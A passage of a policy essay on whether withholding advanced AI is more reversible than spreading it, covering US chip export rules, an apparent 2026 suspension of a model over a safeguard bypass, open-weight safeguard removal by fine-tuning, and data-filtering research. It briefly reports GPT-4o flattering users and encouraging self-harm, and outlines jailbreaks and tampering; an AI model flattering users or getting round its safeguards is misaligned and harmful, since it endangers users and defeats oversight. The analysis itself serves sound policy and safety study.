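# Irreversibility in AI strategy: spreading advanced AI compared with withholding it

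## The claim that spreading AI cannot be undone and withholding it can

Governments of countries with leading AI companies, above all the United States, have to decide how widely to let advanced artificial intelligence spread. They set rules on who may buy the most powerful chips, and they can restrict who may use or copy the best models. A government that lets these chips and models spread may gain growth at home and customers abroad, but it may also arm people it has reason to fear. A government that withholds them risks losing that growth and those customers.

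One argument for initially withholding advanced AI is that a government can release it later, but nobody can recall it once it has spread. On this view, a government unsure how dangerous AI will prove should start by withholding it, though not forever, because restrictions don't fully stop a technology from spreading. The argument relies on what economists call option value, the extra value of a choice that leaves a later, better-informed choice open.

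### What there is to spread or withhold

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The model's weights, a long series of numbers set by training on a great many examples, determine that output. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. According to a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer being able to monitor it, and can retrain it, for instance on a language the developer neglected or to remove its safeguards. Altering a finished model takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a new one.

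Other developers offer only hosted access. They keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send questions and get answers through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse and close an account. NTIA describes two arrangements in between. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a system in stages so that problems at one stage have time to surface before the next.

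Training and running a large model takes specialised processors, usually called AI chips, which only a few companies can make. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on roughly 25,000 chips of an older type, and 50,000 of the later H100 chips from the American company NVIDIA would cost about $1.25 billion. A chip has a physical location, but its owner can rent out its computing power to a customer in another country.

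Know-how is less tangible. It consists of the research ideas and practical skill that let a team train a good model, and much of it is in people's heads. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) classes research ideas with model weights as the field's core secrets. It gives the example of a researcher at an American company who visits their home country, an adversary of the United States, where officials won't let them leave until they reveal something confidential.

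### Denial, diffusion and the export licence

Denial means withholding advanced models, chips or know-how from rivals or the public. Diffusion means selling, sharing or publishing them widely. Few governments pursue only one, and the choice between them depends largely on whom a government wants to keep out. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small pariah states. They think it implausible that American companies could keep their secrets from another superpower, and warn that trying would drive away the foreign researchers those companies depend on.

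Governments usually withhold technology through export licensing. A government lists the goods and destinations it wants to control, and sellers must apply for permission to ship a listed item to a listed destination. In the United States, they apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS announces in advance how it will review each class of application. Under a "presumption of denial", it in practice refuses the application, while under "case-by-case review", officials consider the particular buyer and use.

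In January 2026 BIS ended its presumption of denial for sales to China of NVIDIA's H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, and of chips with similar or lower performance, and began reviewing applications case by case. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), an applicant has to certify that there are enough of the chips for American buyers, that making more for China will not use up factory capacity those buyers need, and that the customer has adequate security. A third party in the United States has to test the product before it is exported. Exporters still needed a licence after the change, but they were more likely to get one.

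Licences can also cover more than chip sales to named countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, despite its name, mainly restricted exports. According to CSIS, eighteen allies and partners had nearly free access to advanced chips, most other countries were each capped at about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, and China, Russia and other arms-embargoed states faced a presumption of denial. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, but it did not cover published weights, which gave developers a reason to publish.

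BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the replacement dropped the control on weights and added a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

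### Two pictures of what AI is

Whether it is wiser to withhold AI or to spread it depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be, and the two most influential views of this lead to opposite conclusions.

In the superweapon world, advanced AI gives whoever holds it decisive or catastrophic power. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this power. A state might gain a weapon that subdues its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure in a single attack. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly", for example by learning to locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, which would leave the rival unable to strike back. They also fear small groups, since a capable model could help a terrorist make a self-replicating pathogen. They therefore propose to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat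 enriched uranium".

In the general-purpose technology world, AI resembles electricity, and nations gain mainly by adopting it widely. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the fullest case for this view of technology. Ding argues that countries rose in past industrial revolutions by working a general-purpose technology into many sectors of their economies, which takes decades, rather than by dominating a few new industries before anyone else. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund, recalls that the belief in dominating new industries was influential in the 1980s, when American policymakers feared that Japan would overtake the United States through its lead in consumer electronics and semiconductors. If Ding's account holds for AI, a few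 months' lead with the best model would matter little.

The diffusion Ding describes happens mainly within a country. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make the further claim that a nation also gains by spreading its technology abroad. Alvin Graylin is a technology fellow at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser is a former US intelligence official. They too compare AI to electricity, and they write that a "deployed commercial AI model is not enriched uranium". They argue that American models should stay available worldwide because foreign customers who lose access will turn to Chinese ones.

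Each side accepts part of the other's picture. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the comparison with electricity and want their own country to adopt AI quickly, but they object that the comparison leaves out the danger. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that a model with strong hacking ability could, if its safeguards failed, give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure. A government in 2026 can find evidence for both pictures in the same model, which may write software for millions of firms and also find the security holes in it. The harm from a mistake differs greatly between the two pictures. If AI is a superweapon, spreading it could end in mass death or subjugation, whereas if it is a general-purpose technology, withholding it would reduce growth and lose foreign customers, and with them some influence abroad.

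### The argument in five steps

1. Diffusion cannot be undone. A government cannot take back weights, chips or know-how that others already hold.
2. Denial can be relaxed. What a government withholds today it can release tomorrow.
3. Evidence will arrive about which of the two worlds is the real one.
4. A government that is unsure should therefore lean towards denial.
5. Denial decays, losing its effect through leaks, substitutes and cheaper methods, so the lean has a time limit.

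Different authors supply different parts of this, and most of them were writing about something narrower than national strategy.

The claim that diffusion cannot be undone is the more plainly stated of the two. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington research institute, calls releasing weights "effectively irreversible" because nobody can recall them if a dangerous ability is discovered later or a new technique unlocks one. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis on which nominees of more than thirty countries and international organisations advised, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) agree that "open-weight releases are irreversible" and conclude that developers have to foresee the harm before they publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains nearly the same statement, that model risks spread "internationally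 and irreversibly once weights are released". Hendrycks and colleagues extend the point to know-how with the example of a bioweapon "cookbook", which anyone could exploit indefinitely once it was published. All four sources describe information that has become public. The general argument also covers chips, but a chip held by a known buyer is a different case.

Authors more often assume than argue that a policy of withholding AI can be relaxed. Such policies have been relaxed before, as with the easing of the H200 rules and the abandonment of the AI Diffusion Rule.

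In 2024 NTIA declined to recommend restrictions on published weights and proposed a monitoring programme instead. The Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, says the government would measure how far open models lag behind the best private ones, develop benchmarks, keep expert staff, and then act on the findings, with restrictions if needed. NTIA also expected evidence to arrive, but it favoured leaving open release unrestricted in the meantime. It acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the models in question had been released. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed to harm.

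The published position closest to the lean towards denial is in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models. It argues that release creates permanent and widely distributed access, and concludes, "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all." This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different rule for dual-use technologies in general. They say governments should let a technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it favours attackers and the harm could be catastrophic. A government can apply that rule only once it knows which kind of technology it has, and the lean towards denial is advice for the period before then.

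Hendrycks and colleagues write that keeping dangerous AI from malicious users is "not a permanent solution", but that it gives time to harden infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Graylin and Rosenwasser think that chip restrictions have gained very little time, since the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while they were in force.

### Three meanings of "reversible"

In the argument that withholding AI is reversible and spreading it is not, "reversible" can mean at least three things. A decision is legally reversible if the government can lawfully withdraw it, physically reversible if the government can recover what it handed over, and reversible in the fullest sense if the government can restore the situation that existed before.

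Withdrawing permission, recovering what was shared and restoring the earlier situation are different ways of undoing a decision to share. Suppose a woman lends her neighbour a house key and later regrets it. She can withdraw her permission with one phone call, whether or not she ever gets the key back. If he returns it, she still cannot tell whether he had a copy cut, so she has not recovered her old security. Changing the locks would restore that security even if the key never turned up. If she instead refuses him in March, she can still offer him the key in June, but by then he may have come to an arrangement with someone else on the street.

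The argument usually compares a physical fact about spreading AI with a legal fact about withholding it. Nobody can collect the copies of published weights already in circulation, whereas the examples of relaxed restrictions are cases where an agency changed its rules.

By changing its export rules, the American government can stop future chip deliveries far more easily than it can retrieve chips already abroad. When its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS let qualifying shipments already aboard a carrier finish their journey under the old rules until 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence. For chips already abroad, the government had to regulate what their owners did with them.

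Reversing a June 2026 order to withhold AI models may not have undone its effects. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that on 12 June BIS directed the American company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised it as free of borders. By 1 July the Commerce Department had reversed its ban on Fable 5, but Graylin and Rosenwasser judged that the loss of trust among users around the world would be "difficult to repair". They oppose such controls and were writing less than three weeks after the order, too soon to know how many customers had left for good.

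## Published weights and hosted models

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because only the company and its cloud partners held the weights. If Anthropic had published them, neither it nor the Commerce Department could have shut the model down. Hosted access is the easiest kind of sharing to stop. The claim that the spread of AI cannot be undone is strongest for published weights.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

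A model's weights are a file, and every copy works as well as the original. A model with 120 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes 240 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The model can run without an internet connection, so the developer cannot shut it down remotely.

NTIA concludes that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access" to them. A developer can take the file down from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls distribution. Licence terms also do little to control how people use the weights. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which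 Meta's licence prohibited.

Developers know when they publish a model's weights that they can't withdraw them. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, said the standard for an open release was high and added, "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Deprecating a model means retiring it, which a company can do when the model runs only on its own servers.

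Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published later, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Many of those downloads may be repeats, but one remaining copy is enough to distribute the model again.

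Even a company that competes by publishing weights accepts that it cannot take them back. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that released an open-weight model the day after the Fable 5 order, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety. The framework calls the asymmetry between opening a model and closing it one of the defining features of managing the risk. Because a developer loses most of its controls on release, the framework calls for pre-release tests with a warning threshold set at a lower level of dangerous ability than for a hosted model.

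A developer's safeguards do not reliably survive the publication of a model's weights. Some are separate programs that screen questions and answers, and a user with the weights can leave these out. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, which further training, or fine-tuning, can undo. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of published text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and they hold that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that an altered copy spreads as easily as the original, so only one person has to do the work. Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken safeguards unintentionally.

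Withdrawing a published model can still reduce its use. The largest models need hardware that most people rent from commercial data centres. A government could press data-centre companies to stop hosting a model, and casual users would probably move to something else. NTIA suggests that a model's size and how heavily people use it affect how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. Tse and colleagues think that misuse of the largest open-weight models is for now mainly a risk from well-resourced groups, because running and altering such models takes a lot of computing power and skill. But those groups are the least likely to depend on a public website or a cooperative data centre. Withdrawal therefore works best against small groups without their own hardware and worst against a rival state.

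### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 shows how much more a developer can do when it has kept the weights. The developer, Anthropic, gives most of the chronology in two posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

- 9 June 2026: Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. It put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.
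- 12 June: At 5:21 pm Eastern time Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order to cut off foreign nationals, and it shut both models off for everybody. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, 9to5Mac reported, and new sessions ran on other models.
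- 26 June: The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government.
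- 1 July: Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

During the 18 days the controls lasted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Because everyone used the model through Anthropic's safeguards, the company could apply the correction to every user. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version but can't make people install it, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

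The government's legal power to order such a shutdown is less certain than the company's technical power to carry it out. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a model a question and gets a reply. Anthropic objected to the order but complied. A company that went to court instead might keep its model running during the case, or might win. A government that counts on switching off a hosted model therefore depends partly on the owner's cooperation.

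#### What the shutdown could not take back

Anthropic's customers had used Fable 5 for three days before the order, and its output was already on their own computers. This hardly matters for most of the output, such as essays and ordinary software. It matters more if someone had obtained a working method of breaking into a system, because the method would stay useful until the system's owner fixed the vulnerability. Shutting off the model also would not have removed an attacker who had already broken in.

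Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days as a condition of using Fable 5, so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. This gave it a record of what people had asked. A company with such a record can look for people who obtained something dangerous and warn those at risk. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such record.

Competitors can also use a hosted model's outputs to build models of their own. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, so that the new model acquires some of the older one's abilities. The practice has become a diplomatic issue, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions over it in July 2026, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Anthropic has told the US Senate that operators tied to the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen laboratory ran 28.8 million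 conversations through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *BIS Export Settlements Hit a Weekly Cadence, From Lambda Research to Plexon*. This is one company's accusation against a competitor, but if it is roughly right, some of a hosted model's abilities can spread even if its developer never releases the weights. There is little time for copying on that scale when a model is available for only three days, but plenty when a popular model stays available for a year.

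Hosting a model also keeps access revocable only while the weights stay secret. NTIA cites a Meta language model that leaked online in 2023, when Meta was sharing it only with approved researchers. After a leak or theft, the owner can still close its customers' accounts, but, like a developer that published its weights, it can't take the model back from others who have copies.

#### What the shutdown withheld

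The order may also have kept little from attackers. Anthropic says that in its tests many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it wanted its product back on sale, and the Commerce Department at first took the danger more seriously. But if Anthropic is right, the order took Fable 5 away from its many legitimate users without denying attackers this particular ability.

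Being able to switch a model off matters most when the model can do something dangerous that no freely available model can. The underlying model may well have been such a model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The dispute was over whether the Amazon researchers' technique gave access to those abilities, and Anthropic says it did not.

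### How permanent is the effect of a release?

A copy of published weights can last indefinitely, but it may matter less over time, because the model doesn't improve unless somebody works on it, while the best models keep getting better. Published models also tend to be behind the best models when they are released. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, estimated in May 2026 that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. National Law Review reports that in July CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier.

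How much this ageing helps depends on the harm that a government fears. If it worries mainly about a rival state's economy or armed forces, the rival's position relative to its own is what matters. A two-year-old model will give the rival little advantage over a country that has moved on to much better ones. The government cannot take back a released model, but it may have less reason to want to as the model ages.

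If a model published in 2026 can give a terrorist the help they need to make a self-replicating pathogen, it can still do so in 2031, even if newer models are far more capable. The old model becomes safer only if vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring improve. Hendrycks and colleagues' worry about a published bioweapon "cookbook" applies to published weights for the same reason.

Cyberattacks fall between these cases. Defenders with newer models can find and fix many of the security holes that an older model would find, so the older model should become less useful against well-maintained systems. It would remain useful against a hospital or water company that has not updated its software for years.

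An old model can also become more dangerous than it was at release. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning can add harmful abilities as well as remove safeguards, and a user can connect the model to search tools and other software that did not exist when the developer tested it. Only well-resourced groups can currently misuse the largest models, but cheaper hardware would make it easier for others to do so. A developer's safety tests before publication may therefore underestimate what people will do with the same model several years later.

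NTIA recommends judging a proposed release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it would add to that of the models and other technologies people already have. Once a better model for some harmful purpose is published, the older one adds little danger, and recalling it would achieve little even if that were possible. But the best published model for each purpose sets the level of ability available to everyone, so each release can raise that level and no later decision can lower it. A government deciding whether to allow a release should ask how far it would raise that level, and for which purposes, rather than how impressive the model is overall.

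### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Since nobody can recall a published model, its developer can try to make it less dangerous before release. The developer first trains the model on an enormous collection of text, from which it learns most of what it knows, and adds most safeguards later by training it to refuse harmful requests. This later training tends to suppress a dangerous ability rather than remove it, so a little fine-tuning can bring the ability back. If the developer removes the dangerous text before the main training, the model doesn't learn the ability, and an attacker has to teach it from the beginning.

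In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Some models learned from the whole collection and others from filtered versions. The filter passed the roughly 92 per cent of documents that contained fewer than two terms from a list of suspect vocabulary. The stricter version removed the rest. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the suspect documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training the model.

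The researchers tested what the models had learned with questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

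They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology text of the kind the filter had removed, in up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. Attackers had previously needed several hundred steps or fewer to undo safeguards added after the main training. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles quickly defeated one of the best of those safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subject.

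This is a large improvement on a very weak standard. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues write that this much fine-tuning "is not a very large amount", and that anyone able to do it could continue for longer at little extra cost. They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good training data. The datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make, and assembling a collection that is actually dangerous may take much more expertise. But they don't know how good such a collection would have to be, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist.

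The filtered models could also use dangerous information when somebody supplied it with the question, as a search tool would. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model handles the subject, helped against this, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. They point out that a model adds less in such cases, since a person who can find the text can also read it. The model might still add a good deal for someone who could not understand the text without help.

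#### Whether filtering would work on the most capable models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and not very capable, and the evidence about larger ones is mixed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford trained language models of up to 1.8 billion weights. They found that filtering reduced performance on the filtered subject more in larger models, according to a summary in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). This is encouraging, but their largest model was smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance* and far smaller than gpt-oss-120b, which has roughly 120 billion weights. Casper and colleagues cite a study that tried a form of filtering with gpt-oss and found it ineffective. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, and complain that developers seldom publish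 enough of them to compare results.

Researchers also differ in how hard they try to break a safeguard. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in this field, because researchers use different attacks and measures of success. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Developers' claims that their published models resist tampering will be hard to compare until such tests become routine.

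Bengio and colleagues find that filtering limits harmful abilities better when it removes a broad area of knowledge than when it targets a narrow behaviour. A developer can leave out much of virology and still have a good general model. Hacking is harder to leave out because a model needs much the same knowledge to attack software as to repair it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. A filter that kept a model from finding vulnerabilities might also make it bad at programming. Filtering may therefore do little to reduce the danger behind the Fable 5 order.

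*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* measures how much computing power it takes to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning. This measure is useful for deciding whether to release a model, because filtering makes a dangerous ability harder to obtain but not impossible. A computing requirement that stops a lone amateur may not stop a well-funded group, and a state could probably meet any requirement that a single laboratory could. For a government mainly worried about amateurs, good filtering could justify publishing some models that it would otherwise want to keep hosted.

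Filtering does not make a release reversible. The developer has to choose what to remove before the main training, so the filter covers only dangers that somebody foresaw. But as CNAS pointed out, much of the worry about published weights concerns abilities people discover after release. A developer can correct excessive filtering by training and publishing a fuller model later, but if it filtered too little, it can do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

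## Chips sold and computing power rented

A buyer can't copy a chip the way it can copy a file of model weights. A rival that buys 10,000 chips will have fewer as they break down, and the seller can refuse to sell it more. A government that regrets selling chips to a rival therefore has a smaller problem than one that regrets the publication of a model. But it still can't get the chips back, and they may run for years.

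### How long a chip lasts

Records of actual machines, which Goedecke cites in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, suggest that AI chips last longer under heavy use than the three years often given as their maximum. He traces the three-year claim to an anonymous investor's post, which quoted an unnamed Google engineer. Titan, an American supercomputer, ran from 2012 to 2019. In the best-cooled part of its cabinets, more than 95 per cent of the chips lasted three years, and from just over 60 per cent to more than 90 per cent lasted six, depending on their position. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired a server containing A100s, which NVIDIA began making in 2020.

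Newer chips may not last as long, since they draw more power and run hotter. SpaceDaily reports that a Meta study of its Llama model found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), memory errors are on average 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on the older A100. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and many of those failures require repair by the supplier. If all of them were permanent, between a fifth and nearly half of the hardware would be lost within a year.

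Most breakdowns are temporary. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, examined two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 NVIDIA chips. Its servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time, or down for about seven minutes a day. Engineers could clear many errors by resetting a chip or restarting its server, although one such recovery took 23 hours. The researchers estimate that a much larger system would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to work around failures. They counted errors rather than dead chips, so their data can't show how many chips a buyer would lose permanently.

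A buyer that loses its supplier will find these breakdowns harder to handle. The memory on an A100 or H100 has spare rows that take over from faulty ones, and Cui and colleagues report that Delta's engineers replace chips that keep failing after the spare rows run out. Without a supplier, the buyer has to take working parts from broken machines or use chips it set aside earlier. The chips' software keeps working, but the buyer may no longer get fixes and updates. The chips can therefore still be used when a supplier refuses parts and service, but not for as long.

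Chips usually lose their commercial value before they wear out, because each generation does more work for the same electricity. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with a limited power supply may do better to replace a working chip than keep running it. The research organisation Epoch AI measured how long each type of chip was used for the largest training runs. For the five types it studied from NVIDIA's V100 onwards, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it in such a run was 3.9 years, ranging from 2.3 to 4.5.

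Companies disagree about how quickly to write the chips off in their accounts. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate of the useful life of some servers while Meta lengthened its own, according to National Law Review. NVIDIA defends an estimate of four to six years.

All these commercial estimates apply to companies that can buy better chips. A rival cut off from new chips will keep its old ones running as long as they work and it has the electricity for them. For a government deciding whether to sell to a rival, how long a chip physically lasts therefore matters more than how long companies take to depreciate it.

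### What one year's sales still supply

A simple calculation shows how the effect of a sale fades. Suppose a rival ends the year with 100 units of computing power, 50 of them from chips that the United States sold it during that year. The United States then stops selling. The calculation makes three further assumptions:

- Each year 9 per cent of the remaining American chips fail for good. This treats every failure in the rate reported by SpaceDaily as permanent, so it may well overstate the loss.
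- The rival runs all the surviving chips at full capacity.
- The other 50 units come from sources that American rules don't affect, such as the rival's own factories, and the growth rate given for them in the table already allows for breakdowns.

Of the 50 units sold, 45.5 remain after one year, 37.7 after three and 31.2 after five. Their share of the rival's total computing power depends on how fast the rest grows.

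| Growth of the rival's other computing power | Share from the one year's sales after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 43% | 38% |
| 25 per cent a year | 42% | 28% | 17% |
| Doubling every year | 31% | 9% | 2% |

The failure rate makes less difference than the growth rate. If 20 per cent of the American chips failed each year because the rival couldn't get parts, the middle row would end at 10 per cent instead of 17 per cent. But going from no growth to doubling every year lowers the final share from 38 per cent to 2 per cent.

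A past sale of chips matters longest when later restrictions work, because the chips a rival already bought remain a large part of its supply if it can't get more elsewhere. If it can, the old sale soon hardly matters, but neither does the decision to stop selling. A government that plans to sell now and withhold later therefore can't count on the chips' aging to undo the effect of the sale if withholding succeeds.

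The calculation counts all computing power equally, which overstates how useful old chips are. Five-year-old chips use more electricity for the same work and are less suitable for training the largest new models. They remain useful for running models and training smaller ones.

NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, in one quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. That would be about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, the price implied by CSIS's estimate for the H100, or fewer if the H200 cost more. If 9 per cent failed each year, about 60,000 would still work after five years, more than twice as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

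Models trained on the chips will outlast them. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and its owner can keep the weights indefinitely. If the United States could destroy every chip it had sold five years earlier, the rival would still have the models it had trained and whatever its researchers had learned from their experiments. It could run those models on chips from anywhere. Even a year or two of sales could therefore have effects that recovering the hardware would not undo.

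### Stopping sales while the chips stay in use

A government can quickly stop chip deliveries to a rival, and sometimes the seller stops them itself, but the rival still has the chips it already received. On 17 November 2026 NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, and The Straits Times reports that she did not explain why. Her announcement did not affect the chips delivered in the previous quarter.

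A government can also limit how fast the stock grows. The H200 rules of January 2026 capped total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to American customers, according to the Federal Register (2026). A cap gives officials time to see how buyers use the first chips before many more arrive.

#### The May guidance

In the spring of 2026 the American government discovered that its controls on chip sales had been looser than it intended. Since November 2023 it had required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The AI Diffusion Rule later absorbed this requirement, and when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, exporters became unsure whether the requirement still applied. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026)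 reports officials' concern that companies such as Alibaba could buy servers with Blackwell chips, NVIDIA's most advanced, through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Nobody has published a reliable count. One unnamed source, quoted in the *South China Morning Post* and cited by Tom's Hardware, thought the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, confirms that exporters need a licence to sell these chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A seller can no longer treat a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company as a Malaysian customer.

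The guidance was much more lenient about chips already delivered. "Until further notice", it doesn't require genuine data-centre operators to stop using, storing or servicing their chips if their activities otherwise comply with the export rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) takes this to include chips that a data centre may have received without a valid licence.

This was only a postponement. BIS did not promise how long it would last or say that the earlier sales had been lawful. It could still demand later that operators stop using the chips or that suppliers stop servicing them. A ban on servicing might be easier to enforce than a ban on use, because some servicing requires parts and staff from American companies.

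#### The November rule

The guidance dealt with chips that Chinese companies bought abroad, but these companies could also rent chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips in the early 2020s, as the United States tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Many of these chips went into data centres that rented computing power to Chinese customers over the internet. One company, Megaspeed, used billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips in this way, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

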